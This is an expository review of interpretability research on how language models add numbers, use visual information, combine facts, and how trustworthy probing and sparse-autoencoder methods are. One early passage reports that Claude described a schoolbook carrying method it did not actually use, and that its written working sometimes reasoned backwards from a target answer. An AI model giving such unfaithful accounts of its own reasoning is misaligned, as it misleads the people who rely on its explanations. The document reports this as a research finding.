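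Claude also uses the same features in text that isn't written as a sum. Lindsey and colleagues found the one for 6 and 9 active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Claude could not do this by memorising the answer to "36+59=", so it must have learned something more general.

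### The method Claude reports

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before. As Claude said, it looks up 6 + 9, but the graph shows that it roughly estimates the whole sum instead of carrying the 1 and adding the tens separately.

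They think the mismatch arose because Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through adjustments to its weights that no text described. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about why it succeeds or fails. A model's written working can also be misleading. In another case, the graph showed that Claude had chosen an intermediate result by reasoning backwards from the answer it was meant to reach.

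### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied the original neurons directly. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the middle and later layers produce the answer. To measure how much these parts explain, they replaced the activity of everything else with its average and calculated

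faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (whole model − baseline)

Each term in the faithfulness measure is the right answer's score relative to that of the highest-scoring answer, and the baseline is a model in which every part's output has been replaced by its average. In the smaller Llama model, the circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

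Most of these neurons followed crude rules. One responded to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and made those answers more likely. Others responded when a number was even or fell within a certain range. A program matched 91% of the most important neurons to such rules. When the researchers removed all the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, while accuracy on other problems fell less.

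Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Many rules each make the right answer slightly more likely, and no single rule determines it. In Pythia, the rules developed gradually over training. Unlike in grokking, there was no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with the way models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that they could describe the activity for a number *a* fairly well with nine quantities:

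*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

For each value of *T*, the numbers lie around a circle. On the circle with *T* = 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 36 share a position because they have the same last digit. The first quantity grows steadily with *a* and stretches the circles into a helix.

The models appear to add with the clock method that Nanda and colleagues found in a small network. With *T* = 10, each step is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, or five steps, so the sum ends in 5.

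To test the description, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a sum and then patched in activity for the original number. In GPT-J, the real activity raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 units at the best layer. Activity reconstructed from the helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while activity reconstructed from a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. The most important 1% of neurons were enough to get 80% of the sums right, and replacing these neurons with formulas based on the helices preserved about 75% of the performance.

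They couldn't find the step that combines two helices into one. They suspect that the models use an identity such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

but could not isolate that computation. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama than in the other two models, so they think Llama probably uses additional methods.

### How far the accounts agree

The accounts overlap. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call it part of a circle with *T* = 10. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* had already described separate computations for the sum's rough size and for properties such as whether it is even. But it attributed the second mainly to attention, while Kantamneni and Tegmark found that MLPs do most of the computation in GPT-J.

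Ameisen and colleagues see their rough-size and last-digit features as versions of the same scheme. They also found features that circles can't describe, such as one for answers that begin with 95. They prefer the term "graph of heuristics" because simple rules feed into more precise ones. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) still sorts earlier work into algorithmic and heuristic camps, and tries to connect them by following multi-digit addition through the layers of a Llama model.

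*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reconciling the explanation based on simple rules with the one based on circles. It identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that account for most of that layer's contribution to addition. The neurons form groups, and each group adds the two numbers on a circle of one size, with *T* equal to 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Many individual neurons still seem to follow simple rules. For example, two respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and without them the model gives more probability to neighbouring wrong answers. So neurons that follow simple rules can together carry out a calculation on circles.

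These neurons also suggest how Llama might combine the two numbers. The trigonometric identity requires products, and Llama's MLPs can compute them because they multiply two readings of the input. On questions about dates and times, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one number from each reading. (A neuron that multiplies in this way also doesn't have the limit that made lookup-table features necessary in Claude's replacement model.) For plain sums, though, every neuron took both numbers from both readings, which makes this step harder to interpret. GPT-J's simpler MLPs don't multiply readings, so GPT-J must combine the numbers in some other way.

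Feucht and colleagues also found that Llama uses the same neurons to work out which month is six months after August. It adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied activity from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. They could also change the answer by moving the sum around the circles, but only after making the signals many times stronger than normal. For this reason, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by Goodfire, where several of the researchers work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

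| Study | Models | What the explanation consists of | How much it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and 70B | Neurons that follow simple rules | 96% of the right answer's score in Llama3-8B |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Helices that the model rotates | About 75% of the performance of GPT-J's most important neurons |
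| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Paths of features for size and last digit | No overall figure for addition |
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 28 neurons in one layer | Accuracy falls from 95% to 24% without them, and to 86% if they are the only MLP neurons left in that layer |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they don't show which account is best. A model may also use several methods. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that heuristics and exact computation can coexist in one model. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat such mixtures as a general difference between models and people.

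Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) calls Llama's circuit a general and reliable algorithm, and argues that the model should handle new examples as long as the circuit controls its answers. When the circuit doesn't control the answer, the model can be wrong even if it produces the right sum inside the circuit.

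### Which sums fail

If these accounts explain the skill, they should also help explain its failures. GPT-J gets 19.5% of two-digit sums wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, which is when a failure to carry should mainly occur. They conclude that carrying isn't the problem, although the lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence than a direct demonstration.

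They suggest that GPT-J's errors arise when it turns the finished sum into an answer. The scores it gives to possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 above or below the right one also score highly. Scores are also slightly higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why low answers are more common and why the model has more trouble with large numbers. Errors of 10 also fit the account of how Claude adds, in which the last digit can be right while the rough size is wrong.

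This explains the kind of mistake better than it explains which sums go wrong. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, slightly more rules applied to the failed problems, though the researchers had first suspected that too few did. But the rules' total contribution to the right answer's score was a little lower for the failures. This nearly restates the result, since a model fails when another answer scores higher than the right one. It doesn't explain why the rules contribute less to some right answers than to others.

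A stronger test would measure the mechanism on some of the 10,000 sums and then predict which of the others fail. Its predictions would have to be more accurate than a simple forecast that large numbers are harder. Neither analysis does this. Both studies worked out their mechanisms from problems the models answered correctly, so they could have missed any part that interferes only when the models fail.

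Questions about months give the clearest explanation of the model's errors. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of them correctly when the interval was at most a year, and most of its mistakes occurred when the answer passed the end of December. Feucht and colleagues took the model's internal activity from month questions it had got wrong and copied it into ordinary sums. In 63% of cases the model then gave the correct sum for the month question, such as 30 for twenty months after October. The rate was also a little over 60% across all month questions, so the model seems to have added about as well on the ones it got wrong. It apparently makes its mistakes afterwards, when it converts the sum into a month.

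This is a contrastive explanation. Llama does worse on months than on plain sums because months need an extra conversion step, which is unreliable. Feucht and colleagues did not examine how that step works, so they can't yet say why it fails for one month and succeeds for another. They also warn that other models may work differently.

### Why arithmetic might be weaker than translation

These circuits don't explain why a model might be worse at arithmetic than at translation. The closest comparison to translation is a task in which Lindsey and colleagues had Claude give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features shared by all three languages represented the idea of smallness and the request for an opposite, while other features tracked the language. Replacing the language features changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. This shows how a meaning can pass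 between languages, but the graph doesn't measure difficulty, so we can't use it to compare how hard this task is with how hard it is to add 36 and 59.

Arithmetic and translation may differ in how much imprecision they allow. Slight imprecision in a model's internal representation can turn 95 into 94, which makes a sum wrong, but replacing "large" with "big" usually leaves a translation acceptable. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's representations of the numbers 0 to 99 lie close to a straight line, with a fit of 0.997 out of 1. Yet adding numbers along that line would give the right answer for under 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets over 80% of them right. This supports the idea that arithmetic allows little imprecision, but testing the comparison would also require measuring how much translation allows in the same model.

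### Sums with written working

These findings cover a small part of what current models do when they calculate. The studies of single neurons and helices used numbers that each model reads as one token, up to 361 in GPT-J and about 1,000 in Llama. Longer numbers take several tokens, and some models split every number into digits, so addition in these cases must take further steps. Today's models can usually get exact answers to long sums by writing out the working or running code.

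When models write out their reasoning, they do use the schoolbook method. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) examined reasoning on 101 addition problems with four- and six-digit numbers, and found statements that added a carry from an earlier column. So the method that Claude wrongly reported using for 36 + 59 may accurately describe how a model works through a longer sum in writing. The model still has to add the digits in each column internally, so it uses both methods. To get the whole sum right, it must also copy digits correctly and keep track of the columns, which the circuits for two-digit sums don't cover. If the model runs code instead, it only has to write the correct instruction.

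### How often the graphs succeed

Addition is a favourable case for attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them what they considered satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published mainly these successes. Even in those cases, they say, their explanation covers only a small fraction of what happens in the model.

Ameisen and colleagues give holding attention fixed as one of the main reasons their graphs fail. As a result, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. When they asked Claude when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for the correct option but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. A graph would also miss the change that let some Pythia models copy numbers, because that change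 was in which tokens two attention heads attended to.

Sometimes a graph contains too many corrections to explain the model's behaviour. When the researchers gave Claude a request for malware in garbled spelling, almost every node on the garbled words was a correction, so they could not trace why it refused. Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a model's behaviour can depend on one feature suppressing another. For example, Claude's features for being unable to answer are active by default, and a familiar name suppresses them. Leaving out inactive features matters especially when researchers study mistakes, because a model may fail when a feature it needs stays inactive.

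Other features are too narrow to be useful. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Researchers have to group such features by hand, in graphs that can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning. Researchers can also misread a feature. From examples of ordinary text, the team at first thought the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5. They could correct this by checking all 10,000 sums, but most skills have no complete list of cases to check.

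To explain why a model does one task better than another, researchers need a good account of how it does each. If each graph has a one-in-four chance of providing a good account, and the chances are independent, researchers will get good accounts of both tasks for about one pair of prompts in 16. Even a satisfying graph may be wrong, or may be one of several that fit equally well.

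## Explaining why one skill is stronger than another

Even good accounts of how a model does two tasks would not explain why it does one of them better. Researchers would also have to compare the two mechanisms in the same units, find a difference and show that this difference causes the gap in scores. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's own performance a circuit reproduces, so it can't serve as the unit, because circuits for a strong skill and a weak one can both score 90%.

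Two skills are easiest to compare when the tasks differ only in the form of their input. For example, a model can count the bananas in a picture or the times "banana" appears in a list, with the same answer and the same scoring. This is one reason why the best-studied contrast is between text and vision, where current models still make many elementary mistakes.

### What the image encoder holds

Most of the vision-language models that researchers can study have three parts. A vision encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. An adapter converts these lists into the form that a language model uses for tokens, and the language model processes them together with the question. A wrong answer could mean the encoder missed a detail, the adapter lost it, or the language model failed to use it.

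Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tried to separate these causes by getting answers directly from the encoder. In one task, the model is given a photograph with one dot on it and a second photograph of the same scene with four dots, and must say which of the four marks the same point as the first. To answer from the encoder alone, the researchers compared its numbers for the patch under the first dot with its numbers for the patches under the other four and chose the closest match. They then gave the task to a complete model with exactly the same encoder, once with the photographs and once with a blank picture. The table shows accuracy with the encoder DINOv2.

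| Task | Encoder alone | Whole model | Whole model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match points in two photographs of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match similar parts of two objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |

On both matching tasks with four dots, the whole model did worse than the 25% expected from guessing. It also tended to favour the same options whether or not it had a picture.

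Fu and colleagues looked for the cause in three ways. They repeated the direct comparison at each layer of the language model and found that the visual information mostly survived until the last layer. They trained extra tokens to put in front of the question, which hardly helped, so poor wording was not the main problem. They also fine-tuned the encoder, the adapter or the language model, changing the same number of parameters each time. Tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. They conclude that the language model fails to use visual information it receives.

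The comparison favours the encoder, though, because the researchers located the dots, supplied the method of comparing patches, and trained an additional network for the question about distance. The whole model had to find the dots, read their labels and work out what to compare, so any failures at these steps also contribute to the 65-point gap in the first row.

The language model also changes the visual information it receives. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) tested segmentation (marking out the objects in a picture) and found that visual information useful for this task built up over the first two-thirds of the language model, then dropped steeply. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual representations in three models by switching off some of the attention, and the language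 model largely made up for the loss. So the language model can be the main obstacle on one visual task and a help on another.

### How many errors come from unused information

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models have the information they need when they answer a question about a picture incorrectly. They asked two seven-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. When a model gave a wrong answer, they used probes to check whether its internal activity represented both the object and the right answer. It did in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

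A probe can be mistaken, so the researchers also calculated a lower bound. They covered the object with enough noise to weaken the evidence but not enough to change the right answer, and ran the probes again:

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (errors where the probes find nothing) / (errors where they find nothing after adding noise)

For LLaVA, the probes found no evidence in 15.6% of errors. The reported bound of 77.5% implies that they found none in about 69% of the same cases after the researchers added noise. If the probes find nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing, such cases make up at most 15.6 / 69, or 22.5%, of all errors. In the remaining errors, at least 77.5%, the model had evidence that it did not use. The bound for Qwen is 61.0% and depends on the same assumption.

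The researchers also gave the probes the object's location in the picture, so "unused" evidence includes cases where the model attended to the wrong place. To test this, Veikherman and colleagues increased the model's attention to the right region. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had found the evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports the diagnosis, but about three-quarters of the first group of errors remained, so attention to the object is only part of the problem.

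Other studies also find information that models don't use. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, report that the deeper layers often attend to the right part of a picture even when the answer is wrong, and that masking based on this attention improves accuracy in four families of models. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports that probes could read the correct count from a model's activity, but along different directions from the ones that corresponded to its answer. Strengthening the direction for the correct count improved accuracy, while strengthening random directions reduced it. This resembles Datta and colleagues' finding that small models counting letters represented the right count but then gave a different one.

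None of this work covers the leading models of late 2026. Outsiders can't inspect their weights, and the two models that Veikherman and colleagues studied in October 2026 date from 2024 and 2025. Today's best models may use nearly everything their encoders provide and fail on pictures because the encoders miss details.

### The same task in words and pictures

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the circuits a model uses for the text and picture versions of the same task. The five tasks were counting objects, doing arithmetic, identifying an object's colour from its position, recalling a fact about a person or landmark, and judging the mood of a scene. In Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, they looked for the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that reached 80% faithfulness on each version.

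On average, the text and picture circuits shared only 18% of their parts, after a correction for chance overlap. This doesn't explain the difference in accuracy, because different parts can do the same job. Nikankin and colleagues therefore divided each circuit into the parts that process the data (the picture or its text equivalent), the parts that process the question and the parts that produce the answer. They then swapped parts between the two circuits. Swapping the question or answer parts made little difference, but swapping the data parts reduced faithfulness to the level of randomly chosen parts.

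So the two circuits differ mainly in how they process the data. To find the difference, the researchers measured how similar the activity for a picture was to the activity for the equivalent text. The similarity increased from layer to layer but became high only after the model had passed the information on to the question and the answer, so the picture seemed to reach a usable form too late.

They tested this with back-patching, an intervention that runs the model twice. During the second run, they replaced the picture's activity in an early layer with its activity from a later layer of the first run. This gives the model the more text-like version sooner. Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. They also calculated

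share of gap closed = (patched accuracy − picture accuracy) / (text accuracy − picture accuracy)

If a model scored 60% on text, 46% on pictures and 50.6% on pictures after patching, then patching would have closed 4.6 points of the 14-point gap, or 33%. The average was 32%.

The gains varied widely. Pixtral improved by 17.8 points at judging moods, while Qwen2-VL improved by only 0.3 at recalling facts. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and kept the best, which makes some gain likely. Similar patching on the text versions produced smaller gains in about 79% of cases. That supports their explanation, although the models already did better on text and so had less room to improve. About two-thirds of the gap remained, and Nikankin and colleagues say its causes are still unclear.

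*A failure of Imagination* (2026) studies tasks that Qwen2.5 and Pixtral models do better from a picture than from text. A delay in making pictures resemble text can't explain this advantage. A full explanation would have to predict whether a picture or text is easier for each task.

### Recalling two facts in one step

A similar delay can occur with text alone. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to work out that the performer is John Lennon and then recall that his wife was Yoko Ono. Models often fail at such questions even though they can answer both halves separately, so a lack of knowledge can't explain these failures.

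In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied this in six Llama and Pythia models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started with 82,020 questions and removed those a model could answer from only part of the wording, because such answers suggest a shortcut. They then compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts needed to answer them.

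To find out when a model had identified Lennon, researchers copied its activity at the word "Imagine" into another prompt, which led the model to describe whatever the activity represented. If the model then wrote about Lennon, they concluded that the activity already represented him. The connecting name usually appeared in the early layers and the final answer in later ones. This suggests that the model could fail if Lennon's name appears too late. A model runs through its layers only once for each token, and different layers seem to retrieve different facts, so the layers that could have retrieved his wife's name may have already run.

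The timing fits this explanation in some models but not all. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the connecting name first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it didn't. In Llama 2 7B, the difference was only 0.2 layers. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, the name appeared slightly earlier when the model answered incorrectly.

The better evidence comes from back-patching, which Biran and colleagues introduced for this purpose. Back-patching moves activity from a later layer to an earlier one, giving the model another chance to retrieve the second fact. It produced the right answer for up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong. But a question counts as repaired if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Like pass@*k* with a large *k*, this result shows that success is possible, but it doesn't provide a reliable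 way to get the right answer.

Lateness is not the only obstacle. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that the upper layers often fail to use the connecting name even when the model has retrieved it correctly. The form of the name may matter too. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models on artificial facts and asked questions whose connecting name had never appeared in a two-step example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. They then built models that run through their layers twice and pass the connecting name to the second run in the same form as an input token. When trained only on the answers, two of the three versions answered nearly every question.

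This is good evidence that a model needs to receive the name early and in a familiar form. But ordinary language models learn to predict every token, not just answers. When Zhang and Chen trained their new design this way, its accuracy on two-step questions rose and then fell, although it could still recall both facts. The decline occurred in the second retrieval. Removing the effects of the particular training set raised the peak accuracy, but accuracy still fell afterwards.

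Larger models are better at answering two-step questions, but the improvement appears only at large scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested very simple two-step questions about birth years. Only transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% accuracy. Most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text accompanied the question.

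Writing out the reasoning avoids much of the problem. Once a model has written "John Lennon", the name becomes part of its input and goes through all the layers from the beginning. Combining facts without writing out the steps would still be useful. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model able to make two retrievals per written step could in principle reason twice as deeply in the same number of steps.

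### Recalling facts about a picture

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, argue that recalling a fact about a picture is also a two-step problem. To say which country a pictured glacier is in, a model must recognise it as the Perito Moreno Glacier and then recall that this glacier is in Argentina. The researchers tested 14 models, using only pictures whose subject the model could name. They then asked the same questions in text. If a vision-language model had been built on an existing language model, they gave the text questions to that original model instead. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures.

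The team examined five models to find out why. In three LLaVA models, which did much worse with pictures, probes could not identify the pictured object well until the middle or late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which did little or no worse, probes could identify the object from the early layers on. This is a contrastive explanation of why some models have a larger gap than others.

Venhoff and colleagues also tested the cause, using questions that a LLaVA model had got wrong and its original language model had got right. When the language model reads a name, its early MLPs produce activity related to facts about the subject. The researchers copied this activity into the LLaVA model, which then answered 35% of the questions correctly, compared with 16% when they put the activity in random places and 13% with back-patching. This supports the idea that the early MLPs provide something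 the LLaVA models lack. But the copied activity may contain part of the answer, so the result is weaker evidence that recognising the object sooner would be enough.

The effect of written reasoning depended on the model:

| Model | Text | Picture | Text, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
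| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66% | 63% | 70% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

Reasoning closed the gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o and nearly closed it for Pixtral-Large, but LLaVA-MORE's gap stayed at 18 points. The stronger models in the table are now old too, and the researchers could not examine the internals of Gemini or GPT-4o.

These results may help explain why extra reasoning did so little for some models on the pictures in *Humanity's First Exam*. If a question is about a famous glacier, a model can write down the glacier's name and work through the rest of the problem as text, but it can't do the same for the arrangement of steam above a row of mugs, which has no name.

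### From holding information to using it

"The model has the information" can mean several things. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* separates these meanings using a task small enough to check almost completely. Its author, Ioannis Tsiokos, trained networks with about 40,000 parameters on a simple game. In each round, the network receives four weights, each in one of five slots. A low total in slot 1 turns a hidden switch off, a high total turns it on, and a middle total leaves it unchanged. The network must predict the probabilities of a low, middle or high total in the next round, which depend on the switch. The totals in the other four slots don't matter.

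Before training, a simple probe could read the total of any slot 24% to 37% of the time. After training, it could read slot 1's total 97% to 98% of the time, but the other totals, which the game did not require, only 5% to 10% of the time. A more flexible probe could still read those other totals about 38% of the time, so training had made them harder to read but had not erased them. In another version of the game, all five totals mattered, and the simple probe could read each of them 88% to 95% of the time. The networks seem to have kept what the task required, although the two versions differ in other ways too.

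Even the total in slot 1 was not good enough to make the networks reliable. Their average error was very small, but on some specially constructed sequences the error was about as large as if the switch were in the wrong position. In a later set of three networks, almost all the mistakes about whether a total was low, middle or high were near the boundaries between these categories.

Tsiokos distinguishes five achievements and tests them separately. Where the table gives three numbers, they come from three training runs with different random seeds.

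| Achievement | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | A probe can read the total | 97–98% for slot 1, 5–10% for the others |
| Computed | The network can output the exact totals | Networks trained to do this got all five right on 79–84% of boards |
| Accessible | The totals reach the part that makes the prediction | Connecting them reduced misread boards from 331, 725 and 637 to 117, 43 and 39 |
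| Preserved | Further training leaves the calculation intact | One update for prediction left 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 cases correct, where all had been correct before |
| Reliably used | Predictions pass every test | With exact totals supplied, one network in three passed |

The form of the information also mattered. When each possible total had its own input, networks misread 0, 0 and 2 of the 24,435 possible boards. When the same totals came as ordinary numbers, they misread 317, 121 and 10. The networks may have made more errors because they had to distinguish values as close as 12 and 13, but Tsiokos did not test this.

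These distinctions clarify the studies of larger models. The probes of Fu and colleagues show that visual information is recoverable, and giving extra attention to the right object tests whether the model can access that information. Zhang and Chen's models still preserved two facts but became worse at using them. But the numbers from the game are weak evidence of how often each kind of failure occurs elsewhere. A model with seven billion parameters is about 175,000 times larger than the game model. Even in the small game, Tsiokos could not explain 19 of the 42 failed sequences he examined.

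### Mapping skills by changing the weights

Comparing skills two at a time would take far too long to explain a whole capability profile. Some researchers instead change a model's weights and measure the effect on many skills at once. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, try to damage one skill while sparing the rest. They add a low-rank change to each weight matrix *W*:

new *W* = *W* + *c* × *BA*

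Here *c* is a fixed number, and *B* and *A* are thin matrices. If *W* has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers, but *B* and *A* together contain only 8,192 at the rank the researchers mainly used. The researchers train *B* and *A* to make right and wrong answers to one kind of question equally likely, with a penalty for changing how the model handles ordinary text.

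In Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, this reduced accuracy at translation by 20 percentage points, but average performance on a set of 24 skills fell only from 50% to 49%. The researchers used the size of the change in each layer to locate the skills. Basic language skills were strongest in the early and middle layers, complex reasoning in the middle and late layers, and creative tasks in the last layers.

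Such a map doesn't explain how good the model is at each skill. Unplugging a lamp turns it off, which shows that the plug is necessary but not why the lamp is dimmer than the one beside it. Similarly, a change that ruins translation affects something translation needs, but that may have nothing to do with why the model translates better than it reasons. Other changes may also have the same effect, as Fu, Duan and Cai acknowledge.

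The size of the damage also can't be compared directly across skills. When a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Making the two answers equally likely can therefore lower accuracy by 45 points for a skill that starts at 95%, but by only 10 points for one that starts at 60%. A larger drop may just mean that the skill was stronger to begin with.

Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, change the weights without aiming at any skill. A weight matrix amplifies some directions in its input more than others, and its singular values measure how much. The researchers replace each singular value *σ* in the MLP matrices with

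*σ*^(1+*α*) × *g*^(−*α*)

where *g* is the geometric mean of the matrix's singular values. A positive *α* makes the values more unequal, and a negative one makes them more equal. For example, if the values are 4, 1 and 1/4, then *g* is 1, and an *α* of −0.15 changes them to about 3.2, 1 and 0.31.

They tested five Llama and Qwen models on 118 groups of questions and several other benchmarks. Large positive values of *α* tended to harm language understanding and deduction, but the effects varied considerably between models. The most striking change came with an *α* of −0.15, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 32.4% to 55.1% when the model was told to answer without written reasoning.

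Nobody had trained the model further, so it must already have had most of what it needed to solve the additional problems. Its original score understated its competence. But the experiment doesn't show what had kept the model from solving those problems before, or why the same model gained at most 1.6 points on MATH, a set of harder problems, and only with a change in the opposite direction.

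## Whether findings about circuits can be trusted

The mechanistic explanations of addition, recall and vision all depend on methods for finding features and circuits, and these methods can produce convincing results that explain nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that several common methods, including probes and some causal tests, give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing and so have no skill to explain.

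Their title refers to *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, a brain-scan study by Bennett, Baird and colleagues. The researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Such a scan typically divides the space into about 130,000 small blocks, called voxels. The analysis tested each voxel for a change in signal while the photographs were showing. With a commonly used threshold, it found an active cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column.

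The mistake was to run many tests without correcting for their number. Noise alone passes the threshold in about 1 of every 1,000 tests, so it would pass about 130 times in 130,000 voxels. When Bennett and colleagues made the correction, no active voxels remained, even at much looser thresholds. Yet 26% of the relevant articles in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 lacked this correction.

Researchers who study language models can make the same mistake. Biran and colleagues, for example, counted a two-step question as repaired if back-patching worked for any of 496 pairs of layers. If each pair had a one-in-1,000 chance of working by luck, independently of the others, at least one would work 39% of the time (1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁶). A stricter test would choose one pair of layers using half the questions, then count repairs only on the other half.

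### What a random network contains

Random networks can pass tests by more than luck, because their activity carries information about their input. If the word "wonderful" always produces similar activity, a probe can learn to associate that activity with good reviews, even though the network never learned what the word means.

Méloux and colleagues demonstrated this with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained probes to tell from its activity whether a film review was positive, and then trained the same probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. They calculated

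*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

If seven of the 100 random networks did at least as well as the real one, *p* would be 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. Every layer of the real BERT did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies.

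The control can also support a finding. In a small Pythia model, probes estimated the coordinates of places from the model's activity as it processed their names. The model's input representations of the names already accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and probes could still recover 38% after random layers. Probes on the trained model's last layers did clearly better, so training had added some information about location.

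The researchers tested all these probes on held-out examples, which were not used to train them. These tests detect a probe that has memorised its training examples, but not one that reads information already present in the input.

Sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for finding features, have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity *x* as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

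*x* ≈ *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *b* is a constant, each direction *dⱼ* is a candidate feature, and *zⱼ* is how active that feature is. Most of the *zⱼ* are zero at any moment. The transcoder used to produce Claude's attribution graphs is closely related to this method.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. A Llama model wrote a description of each feature from text that activated it, then used the description to judge which words in other passages would activate the feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced the input words with noise.

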